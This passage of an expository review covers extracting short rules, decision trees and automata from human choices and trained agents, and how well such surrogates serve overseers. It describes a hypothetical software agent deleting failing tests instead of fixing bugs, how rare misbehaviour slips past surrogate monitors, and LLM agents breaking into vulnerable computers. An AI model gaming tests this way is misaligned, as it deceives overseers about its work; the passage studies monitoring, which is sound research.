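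Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) did this for choices between gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Their dataset had 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier one. In a typical problem of this kind, someone chooses between a certain $10 and a 50 percent chance of $25, which is worth $12.50 on average. Expected utility theory replaces each amount with its subjective value, which usually grows more slowly than the amount itself. If subjective value is the square root of the amount, the certain $10 is worth 3.16 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the person takes the $10. Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, for example by giving small ones extra weight.

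Both theories are simple in that their formulas are short, but a person who followed them would still use every payoff and every probability as cues. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to find the best possible curves for each theory, so a bad choice of curve can't explain the theories' shortfalls.

| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
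| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

Prospect theory comes within 2.5 percentage points of the network, and none of 21 other published theories did better. The mixture of theories, which Peterson and colleagues designed to be interpretable, closes almost three-quarters of that gap. It has two curves for the value of money, one of which gives losses more weight than gains, and two for probabilities, one of which inflates small chances. It blends the curves in proportions that vary from problem to problem. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model does not use the curves and predicts a fixed share of mistakes.

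Anyone can plot and understand the four curves, but two further neural networks, which receive both gambles as input, determine how the curves are blended. Peterson and colleagues found that the choice of value curve depends mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs vary. People therefore value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which a theory that scores each gamble separately can't capture.

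When data were limited to the amount earlier studies had, theories devised by researchers predicted choices better than the flexible networks did. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, human decisions appeared simpler than they are partly because researchers had too little data to detect the complexity.

### Two-player games

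The gap was larger when people had to anticipate another person's choice. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. Each player had two options, the payoffs were eight whole numbers, and nobody learned the results until the end.

Suppose you choose between A and B while another player chooses between C and D. A pays you 20 if the other player picks C and 30 if they pick D. B pays you 40 if they pick C and 5 if they pick D. If you assume they choose at random, you pick A, because it is worth 25 on average and B only 22.5. If you think one step further, you notice that the other player always earns more with C, so you expect C and pick B. B is also your part of the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

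Zhu and colleagues scored theories by completeness, which is a theory's improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the neural network's improvement. Nash equilibrium reached only 22 percent. A model in which people assume that the other player chooses at random, dislike risk and make errors reached 82 percent. Its rule for errors is

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*η* × advantage of A)).

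In the example, A has an advantage of 2.5 (ignoring the dislike of risk). With *η* = 1 the person picks A 92 percent of the time, and with *η* = 0.2 only 62 percent.

The 82 percent model uses the same *η* for every game. When Zhu and colleagues used neural networks to set both the size of the errors and the number of steps people think ahead separately for each game, completeness rose to 97 percent. With the number of steps fixed at two, it was only one point lower. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for the fact that people find some games harder than others.

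To explain what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with an index based on a few features, such as how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach the equilibrium and how unequal the payoffs are. In 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain when the index was high. But the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounted for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in each.

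### Learning from rewards

People see all the information at once in gambles and matrix games, but in reward learning they have to remember what happened earlier, so the question is how much of the past a model has to keep.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that a recurrent network can predict animals' choices while carrying only a few numbers from one trial to the next and updating them after each result. In one task, monkeys chose between two options that paid off 70 and 30 percent of the time, until the odds swapped without warning. A network with two units, which carries two such numbers, predicted the monkeys' choices best. Across five animal datasets, networks with one to four units matched larger ones and beat every classical model that carried the same number of values.

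In all three human datasets, networks with two to four units still beat classical models of the same size, but networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. Ji-An and colleagues attribute the need for larger networks to harder tasks and richer thinking. They also expected small networks to suffice for the animals, since the animals' tasks offered only two actions. The word "tiny" describes the networks' memory better than their formulas, because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten in a classical model.

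A small memory makes the strategy easier to read. The two-unit network showed that when a choice went unrewarded, the monkey's estimate of that option drifted towards its estimate of the other one, rather than fading to zero as in earlier models. A classical model with this drift predicted almost as well as the network.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, looked for the point at which classical models of people break down. Their 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over time. The classical model keeps one estimate per option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward:

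new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate).

In a model of learning from rewards, someone who expects 50 points, receives 70 and has a learning rate *α* of 0.3 raises their estimate to 56. Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of this model with neural networks, one after another, and tested each version on people whose data was not used to train it. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

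| Model | What it can use from the past | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical model | One estimate per option, plus the last choice | 60.6% |
| Same model with a flexible formula | The same | 60.8% |
| Context model | The same, but each update can depend on all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | Separate, detailed records of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | One detailed record of everything | 68.3% |

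The second row is the most informative. A network that could learn any formula for updating the estimate settled on nearly the classical one and improved on it very little. The formula was fine, but one number per option is too short a summary of the past.

People's reactions to rising rewards show why. Suppose an option paid 40 points and then 60. Starting from 50, with the same learning rate, the classical model's estimate ends at 50.9. If the option paid 80 and then 60, the estimate ends at 59.3, so the model is more likely to choose the option again after the decrease. People choose it again more often after the increase, as if they expected rewards to keep rising.

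People also repeated one option for long stretches and sometimes tried all four in turn. Eckstein and colleagues compressed the sequences of choices with a standard file-compression method. The human sequences shrank by a factor of 1.73, those from the memory model by 1.74, and those from the flexible version of the classical model by only 1.45. A simpler model can thus produce behaviour that is harder to compress, probably because it treats any pattern it can't represent as random.

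The two studies are reasonably consistent. Ji-An and colleagues used a similar task with four drifting options as one of their human datasets, and a memory of 5 to 20 numbers is larger than one estimate per option but still small. It is less clear whether a person could interpret such a memory. Eckstein and colleagues identified its main component as a sensitivity to rewards that rises and falls with experience, but the full memory is still the internal state of a neural network.

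### One rule with three special cases

None of these tasks directly compares take-the-best with its rivals. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using a system that automates the research cycle. Language models write competing theories as programs and design an experiment in which two of them predict different choices. The system recruits people online, compares their choices with each program's predictions, and has a language model revise or replace the weaker theory. In the task, people choose between two products using yes/no ratings from several experts whose reliability they know.

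The system started with take-the-best and weighted addition, which multiplies each rating by the expert's validity and adds the results. After five cycles and 250 participants, the better of its two final theories was a weighting rule with three parameters. One is an exponent *γ*, which can differ from person to person. Each cue with validity *v* gets the weight *v*^*γ*.

Take four experts with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The best one recommends product A, and the other three recommend product B.

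| Exponent | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Same choices as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | Tallying |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | Weighted addition |
| 5 | 0.590, 0.328, 0.168, 0.078 | 0.590 | 0.574 | Take-the-best |

At an exponent of 5 the weights are noncompensatory, so the first expert on whom the products differ decides.

The best theory's error fell from 0.093 in the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. Error here is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option, so typical predictions went from about 30 percentage points off to about 10. On an older experiment by other researchers, the rule's error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighted addition, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying.

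A rule that includes three rivals as special cases has an obvious advantage over each of them, although Jagadish and colleagues did not tune its parameters to the participants' choices. The same short formula covers people who use one cue and people who use them all, so whether a few cues are enough to describe someone's choices depends on that person's exponent.

A second run used graded ratings, such as 4 out of 5, and produced a theory in which each extra point counts for less as the rating rises. Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered their predictions and tested new participants on choices where this theory and take-the-best made different predictions. Participants' choices matched the new theory more often, by 27 percentage points. In another test, people chose an extra point at the low end of the scale over an extra point at the high end 58 percent of the time. Moving the same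 difference up the scale reduced its effect by only 2.9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

So people respond to more than the first cue that differs, at least when all the ratings are on the screen. The system could search only the experiments and kinds of model its designers allowed, and every experiment gave participants a short list of cues with the reliability of each.

### From people to artificial agents

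The methods also work well on artificial agents. Ji-An and colleagues examined a network trained to collect rewards in a simple two-action task. Earlier researchers had concluded from its general pattern of choices that it planned with a model of the task. A trial-by-trial analysis showed that it came much closer to a rule that tracks a single number, the odds that one of two outcomes is currently better, with slight departures that depended on the sequence of earlier trials. A trained agent can therefore have a very short description in a very small task, but people can still infer the wrong one from summary statistics.

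It is harder to say whether agents would share people's reasons for using few cues. The traffic judges had only a few minutes for a case with about twenty features. Leiser and Schatzberg cite a review which found that the main difficulty in using many cues is looking them up, and that people combine them fairly easily once they have them. A neural network doesn't have this difficulty because it receives its whole input at once, though an agent that has to open files one by one might.

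The task itself can also favour a single cue, even without limited attention. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people relied on one cue if they knew how the cues ranked in importance, weighted them equally if they knew only which way each one pointed, and otherwise used a weighted combination. In networks trained on tasks of each kind, with no human limits built in, the unevenness of the weights followed the same order. It was greatest when the cues were ranked, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 means equal weights. Putting all the weight on one cue would score at least 0.5, so the networks leaned towards one cue without ignoring the rest.

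Practice may have the opposite effect. Traffic judges rarely find out whether a sentence worked, so they have little reason to refine their rules. Leiser and Schatzberg describe laboratory work by Nosofsky and Bergert in which people trained for a long time with feedback. The participants' performance rose sharply, apparently because they combined related features into new cues and then checked those one at a time. A trained agent gets far more feedback than any of these people. If it also combines features this way, a short rule may describe its decisions, but only in terms of cues that the agent has put together and nobody has named.

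The experiments on people avoid this difficulty because the researchers chose the cues. Four expert ratings or eight payoffs describe the whole situation. Even then, the best readable models of gambles and games needed a neural network to adjust them to each case. Nobody can make such a list of inputs for an agent that writes software. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that people outside the laboratory are rarely given a table of payoffs.

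The scores also mean different things for people and for agents. Eckstein and colleagues' best models failed to predict almost a third of people's choices, some of which may be inconsistencies that no model could predict. An agent that doesn't randomise has no such inconsistencies, so if a rule predicts 68 percent of its decisions, the other 32 percent are all failures of the rule.

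## How large the trees extracted from trained agents become

An overseer can test a trained agent on far more cases than a psychologist can give a judge. Craven and Shavlik (1995) used this advantage in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, sends inputs to a trained network and builds a decision tree from the outputs. In their experiments, the trees closely matched the networks' predictions and were still comprehensible.

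An agent is harder to copy than a network that labels single cases, because each action changes what the agent will see next. After one mistake, a tree may reach a situation the agent never encountered, so records of the agent's behaviour don't show the right response.

### Copying an agent with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this problem in an algorithm called VIPER:

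1. Let the trained network act, and record each state it meets together with the action it chooses.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action would cost there.
3. Draw a sample of the records in which heavier states appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it with CART.
4. Let the tree act, and record the states that it gets into.
5. Look up what the network would have done in those states, add the answers to the records, and go back to step 2.
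6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

Steps 4 and 5 come from an older method called DAGGER. They record the situations that the tree's own decisions lead to, along with the action the network would take in each.

The weights are VIPER's main addition. They rely on an estimate of what each action is worth, meaning the total score the agent can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The weight of a state is the value of the network's choice minus the value of the worst action available. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball may be flying away from the agent's paddle, so that moving up, staying and moving down are worth 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 points. This state has a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to slip past, the same actions may be worth 5, 3 and 3 points, and the weight is 2. The second state is then twenty times as likely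 to enter the sample, and the tree grows its branches where they matter. (Some networks give only a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithms of the probabilities as values.)

### One check for a pole, thousands for a runner

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on four tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. In half-cheetah, the agent controls the joints of a simulated two-legged runner.

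| Task | Nodes in the tree | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart-pole tree gets the maximum score with a single check, so it is even smaller than the tree for the coronary care unit. It is this small mainly because cart-pole is a simple task. If one check is enough for a task, a network that has mastered it is no evidence of whether capable agents can be compressed.

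Atari Pong is more informative. A tree of 31 nodes was enough to draw with the opponent, one of 127 nodes won by 20 points, and one of 769 nodes won by the maximum 21. DAGGER, which doesn't use the weights, needed 3,459 nodes to win by 20 points and 7,967 to win by 21. All these trees had easier input than the network, which played from the screen image. They received a short list of numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball.

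A tree of 769 nodes is too long to read comfortably, but software can analyze it quickly. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the input numbers could change from a given state before the tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per state. A leading tool for verifying neural networks, applied to a network trained on the same input numbers, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

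In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues could also check whether the tree ever loses, because they knew exactly how the ball moves. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one node at the top of the tree, ran the check again, and proved in under five seconds that the tree now never loses. The original network did not miss from that position, but they had no way of knowing whether it misses from some other one.

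All these sizes are upper limits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, still don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. But better fitting doesn't help if a tree can't represent the agent's policy well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the expert poorly, the extracted policy also performs poorly.

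### Pruning until the score collapses

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tested how much of a tree is necessary by cutting pieces off until it stopped working. For each of ten standard control tasks, they first fitted a tree with up to 1,024 leaves to the recorded decisions of a trained network, the teacher. The table shows the average return (the total score in one run of the task) for seven of the ten tasks.

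| Task | Tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 236 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees roughly match their teachers on the first five tasks but lose about half the return on the two running and walking robots. On another version of the lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that this teacher had overfitted.

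Both studies tested HalfCheetah. VIPER's tree got 96 percent of its network's score, while the newer tree got only 56 percent. But VIPER's tree had nearly five times as many leaves, and its teacher scored less than half as high as the newer tree's. In absolute terms, the newer tree outscored the older network, if the two versions of the simulation are comparable. A thousand leaves seem to be enough for a tree to run fairly well, but the tree falls further behind when its teacher is better. Ringer and Tokic expect more leaves would have helped on the harder tasks.

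Their best pruning method is based on the idea that a tree can do without the nodes it rarely uses. It runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the tree again to measure the return. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately, splitting again as needed down to single nodes. This protects nodes that are rarely visited but vital when they are. Whenever two neighbouring leaves end up with the same action, the method merges them, which doesn't change any decision.

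Two settings define "too far". Suppose the original tree scores 500, each step may cost at most 5 percent of that, and the floor is 80 percent. The pruned tree must then score at least

min(max(previous score − 25, 400), 475).

The next tree needs a score of 455 after a step that left the score at 480, and 400 after one that left it at 410. The 475 at the end keeps the requirement from rising if a pruned tree scores higher than the original.

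With this method the CartPole tree shrank from eight leaves to six at the last step without losing performance. Six is still more than the two that VIPER needed, though VIPER's cart had a slightly different assignment. On most tasks, Ringer and Tokic found a point after which further pruning makes the return fall sharply. LunarLanderContinuous, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, took a more jagged course:

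| Leaves | Average return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves lands better on average than the one with 116. Removing nodes can apparently make a tree worse and removing more can make it better again, so a bad result at one size doesn't rule out a good tree at a smaller one. A tree with 32 leaves fits on a page, which makes this one of the more encouraging results for short rules. However, the scores vary widely, by ±91 points at 32 leaves and ±164 at 116, so some landings must have gone much worse than others.

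The number of leaves is also only a proxy for readability. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the pruned trees, and they point out that a larger tree with familiar cues may be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure cues.

### The price of an exact copy

All the trees so far are approximations, but a random forest, in which many trees vote on the answer, can be copied exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) compiles the forest into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input.

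A forest changes its answer only at the thresholds its trees check, such as "age above 50". These thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest gives one answer throughout each box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for every block of neighbouring boxes. A block with only one answer needs a single leaf. For any other block, the algorithm tries every possible first cut and reuses the solutions for the two smaller blocks that the cut produces.

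The trouble is the number of blocks. With nine thresholds on one feature there are 55 possible ranges, and with eight such features there are 55^8 blocks, or about 84 trillion. Vidal and colleagues' algorithm avoids examining most of them, but its computing time still grew exponentially with the number of features in their 2020 tests. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard. Still, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that modern solvers routinely handle large instances of such problems. On the hardest of the six datasets in the 2020 tests, which had nine features, the algorithm found the shallowest tree in 39 seconds and the one with the fewest leaves in 23 minutes.

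Each forest in these tests had ten trees with at most eight leaves each, and the forests averaged 51 leaves in total. The equivalent single tree averaged 567 leaves when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised leaves. The smallest single tree that copies a vote of small trees can therefore be several times larger than the vote itself, although the difference is much smaller here than for the majority vote among 21 cues. On three of the six datasets, however, the single tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest, in one case with 12 leaves compared with 43.

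Most of the extra leaves cover combinations of features that never appeared in the data, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training cases on only one side, the average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, and its accuracy on new cases fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 percent. But the pruned tree is no longer an exact copy of the forest, because it may disagree with the forest on inputs that are possible but rare.

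Neural networks don't provide a short list of thresholds from which to build a tree. Vidal and colleagues note that methods for simplifying these networks are mostly heuristic and typically can't reproduce their behavior exactly.

### Five drones and fifty features

VIPER copies one agent at a time, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to several agents acting together. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used the idea to check the safety of a whole team of drones. The five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and must capture three stationary targets without colliding. Each drone observes 14 numbers, such as its position and speed, and can send its neighbours one of 128 messages, whose meanings the drones develop during training.

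Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions and fitted one tree per drone with CART. As inputs to the trees, they wrote 50 features by hand, covering spatial information such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages a drone has received, and task information such as the time remaining. They measured fidelity on 20,000 decisions that the trees had not seen.

| Inputs to the tree | Maximum depth | Fidelity |
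|---|---|---|
| The 14 raw numbers | 15 | 78.2% |
| With spatial features | 15 | 89.4% |
| With message features as well | 15 | 94.7% |
| All 50 features | 10 | 91.2% |
| All 50 features | 12 | 95.4% |
| All 50 features | 15 | 97.9% |
| All 50 features | 20 | 98.3% |

The trees of depth 15 had about 1,800 internal nodes each, and those of depth 20 about 4,200. Those extra 2,400 checks removed only a fifth of the remaining disagreement, while better cues removed nine-tenths of it without making the trees deeper. With the full set of features, even a tree of depth 10, which can have at most 1,023 internal nodes, copies the drones better than a tree of depth 15 given only the raw numbers. Good cues also kept Quinlan's chess trees small.

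How well a tree fits also depends on how the agent was designed. Farooq and Iqbal trained two other teams whose drones exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of one of 128 fixed messages. These teams did about as well at the task, but trees matched only 86.3 and 84.7 percent of their decisions. Designers who want a readable agent can therefore make choices before training that help, such as using fixed messages.

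For the safety check, Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. They specified 18 properties, each with a threshold, and the model met 16, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision, for instance, was 0.3 percent, below the threshold of 1 percent. The two failures concerned performance. The drones captured all three targets within 200 steps only 43.8 percent of the time, below the threshold of 50 percent, and they specialised in different roles less often than required.

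These figures are for a model of the trees. To keep the calculation manageable, the model represents the drones in pairs and replaces the others with statistical estimates of their behaviour. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes, and give the results for six of the 18 properties. For the three safety properties among them, the results differed from the model's figures by at most 0.6 percentage points, with collisions at 0.2 percent. The gap was wider for teamwork, where the networks captured all the targets 48.2 percent of the time, 4.4 points above the model's figure.

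The simulations were necessary because high fidelity alone does not guarantee a similar collision rate. If the tree disagrees with the network in 2.1 percent of decisions and an episode lasts 200 steps, the upper bound on the increase in collision probability is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares, which helps explain why the collision figures are so close.

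Farooq and Iqbal suggest that a human auditor extract only the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes, and leave the full tree of 1,800 nodes to the software.

### Formulas in place of fixed actions

A leaf in an ordinary tree gives the same action for every state that reaches it. This suits choices like left or right, but the force of a robot's motor can vary continuously, and a tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth change in force. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the states into regions and give each region a linear formula instead of a fixed action.

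The method starts with one formula for all states and fits it to the network's recorded actions. Then it looks for states where the formula's action is worth least, according to the same kind of value estimate that VIPER uses. It groups these states into clusters, makes the centre of each cluster the centre of a new region, and fits all the formulas again. Every state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. (Mathematicians call such a division a Voronoi diagram.)

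| Task | Number of formulas | Return of the formulas | Return of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a goal around a pit | 3.6 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| MountainCar | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| LunarLander | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb the hill on the right. One run produced only three formulas, and the one for the middle of the valley is

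force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × speed − 1.567.

When the car is standing still at position −0.5, the formula gives a force of −0.64, which pushes it left, away from the goal. If the car passes the same position moving right at a speed of 0.03, the force is +0.55, which pushes it right. Under this formula, the car mostly pushes the way it is already moving. Further up the right-hand slope, the third formula applies full force to the right. A person can understand this policy in a few minutes, which suggests that MountainCar, like cart-pole, is an easy task.

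On the two-legged walker, however, the formulas reach less than three-quarters of the network's return. Describing the 117 regions also takes about 14,500 numbers. The walker observes 24 numbers and controls four joints, so each region needs 100 numbers for its formula and another 24 for its centre. Adding regions does not reliably raise the return. A variant that placed new regions at random ended up with 364 formulas and a lower return, 195.

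### Agents built on language models

Every agent discussed so far receives at most a few dozen numbers and either picks one of a handful of actions or sets a few motors. An agent that repairs software or tests a network for security holes reads and writes text, so its possible actions are unlimited. Attempts to extract a compact model from such agents begin by grouping the actions into a few types.

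Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, took logs of language-model agents fixing code, using websites or serving customers from twelve public datasets, and turned each collection into a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The state is the type of the last action. For the log "search, edit, search, execute", the diagram has arrows from search to edit, edit to search, and search to execute. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, but these small numbers are not a finding about the agents, because the method creates one state for each type of action plus one for the start.

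On new logs, the automata allowed at least 99.7 percent of the steps. They also rejected almost all logs whose steps Cho and colleagues had shuffled, so they capture something about order. But an automaton usually allows several next steps, and the agent takes only one. To see how much the automata help with prediction, Cho and colleagues gave a small language model the recent steps, the automaton's probabilities and some common continuations, and had it predict the type of the next action. It was right between 46 and 81 percent of the time on seven datasets of real logs.

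Even a correct prediction of this kind leaves out most of what an overseer would want to know. "Edit" may be correct whether the agent is about to fix a bug or delete the test that reveals it. In one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton perfectly fitted the logs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues infer that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the model does. If so, the automaton describes the agent's setup better than it describes the model. It can still be useful for monitoring. A classifier that used the automaton's states to predict failure rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one up to 94 percent of the time.

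In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) kept more of the content. They had a language-model agent try to break into each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers 20 times. A language model then sorted the agent's commands and the computers' replies into categories, such as "found a permission that can be exploited". A learning algorithm used the sorted logs to build a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows that each have a probability. The algorithm merged two points in the logs only if what followed them was similar, so a state can reflect more of the past than just the last step.

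The chain for one computer shows that once the agent discovered it could run any command as administrator, it took control immediately in only 30 percent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Other agents can also use the knowledge in the chains. A much smaller language model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts by itself, and in 23 of 60 when software followed the chain and suggested one step at a time.

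Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list several related systems, some of which fit Markov chains to agents' logs to monitor the agents or measure their reliability. VIPER produced a rule that can replace the Pong agent and play equally well, but none of this work has yet produced such a rule for a language-model agent. Cho and colleagues predict types of action, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not measure how often a chain would choose the same command as the agent. Each of their chains also covers only one computer, with runs of at most 20 turns, and they name long trajectories and varied tasks as open problems.

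The chains are not especially short either. Two had 57 and 41 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven states to make it readable. In the 41-state chain, reading one particular file was an important step towards success, but the reduction merged that step into a block of 11 states that mostly contains exploration.

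## What a rule that usually agrees with the agent leaves out

A simplified model can predict an agent's actions nearly all the time and still leave out the one step that matters, because such steps are often rare. Average fidelity changes little when the model misses one, since it counts every decision equally, whether a drone is crossing an empty grid or about to hit another drone. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting surrogates, acknowledges that such overall measures may be inadequate when cases are unevenly distributed or some errors are more serious than others.

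### What 97.9 percent leaves room for

The drone trees agreed with their networks in 97.9 percent of decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that a tree matches its network through 100 steps in a row is

0.979^100 ≈ 0.12.

The chance of getting through a full episode of 200 steps without a mismatch is 1.4 percent. A tree would need a fidelity of 99.95 percent to get through 100 steps without a mismatch 95 percent of the time.

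Real disagreements tend to cluster. Farooq and Iqbal found 68 percent of the disagreements in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range. Clustering makes long stretches of agreement more likely. If disagreements came in runs of ten at the same average fidelity, a new run would start at only 0.21 percent of steps, and the tree would match the network on all 100 steps about 81 percent of the time. When an overseer uses the tree only to predict the network, the network stays in control, so the drift that affects trees acting on their own doesn't arise.

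Many mismatches are harmless, so an overseer may not need 100 steps in a row without one. Rare misbehaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent that repairs software deletes a failing test, instead of fixing the bug, in 1 decision out of 10,000. A decision tree that matches the agent on every other decision but never predicts a deletion has a fidelity of 99.99 percent. Over a million decisions, the agent deletes about 100 tests and the tree predicts none of them.

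To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion, an overseer has to sample about 30,000 decisions, since the chance of seeing none is then 0.9999^30,000, or just under 0.05. Even then, the tree will probably leave deletions out. A sample of that size contains three on average, and programs that grow trees often require a minimum number of cases per leaf to avoid fitting noise. With a minimum of 50, the three deletions have to share a leaf with at least 47 other decisions. If the agent behaved normally in those, the leaf will predict normal behavior. The overseer would need to sample half a million decisions to expect 50 deletions.

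The fidelity test may not reveal the omission either. A test set of 20,000 decisions, the size Farooq and Iqbal used, would have about a 14 percent chance of containing no deletions.

### Low fidelity with a high score, and the reverse

If a surrogate can take over the agent's task, its score gives some idea of whether its disagreements with the agent matter. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compared fidelity and score for agents that play two Atari games. A network first condensed the screen into 16 numbers. For each pair of actions, the method then looked for a state on the borderline between them and recorded which action the agent chose there. This gave 36 states for MsPacman, which has nine actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18. Qian and Zhao fitted trees and simple formulas to the agent's choices.

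In RoadRunner, one tree agreed with its teacher in only 54.7 percent of states, yet scored slightly higher than the teacher. In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with a different agent in 82.9 percent of states and played badly. Both results make sense if some errors affect the score much more than others. Several of RoadRunner's 18 actions probably have the same effect at many moments, so the tree can choose a different one without lowering its score. In MsPacman, one wrong turn next to a ghost can undo a long run of correct moves.

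Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted surrogates to all the decisions that the agents made in 1,000 episodes per environment, rather than to a few borderline states. They also added LunarLander, where two surrogates for one of the weaker agents showed the clearest contrast. A tree agreed with this agent in 78.0 percent of states but achieved only 45.6 percent of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0 percent and achieved 198.4 percent of its return. If the agent stays in charge, the regression's higher return is also a warning sign for an overseer, because a surrogate that lands so much better than the agent is a poor guide to where the agent goes wrong.

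A plain linear regression did far worse than either, with large negative returns. It treats action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so when the regression's output is halfway between left and right, the main engine fires.

Even perfect fidelity can be uninformative. In each of the two Atari games, one agent had settled on a single action. In MsPacman, it chose that action in all 173,506 recorded decisions, so a tree with one leaf copies it exactly. Qian and colleagues set these cases aside, and recommend return as the main measure of a surrogate and fidelity as a secondary one. That ranking suits an overseer who wants to replace the agent with the surrogate, but not one who wants to predict what the agent will do.

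### An audit with planted flaws

Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the Atari agents, so those studies can't show whether a surrogate would have revealed it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted the flaws themselves. Using records from a large stroke trial of the 1990s, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about a patient. They kept the eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

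- The model predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom.
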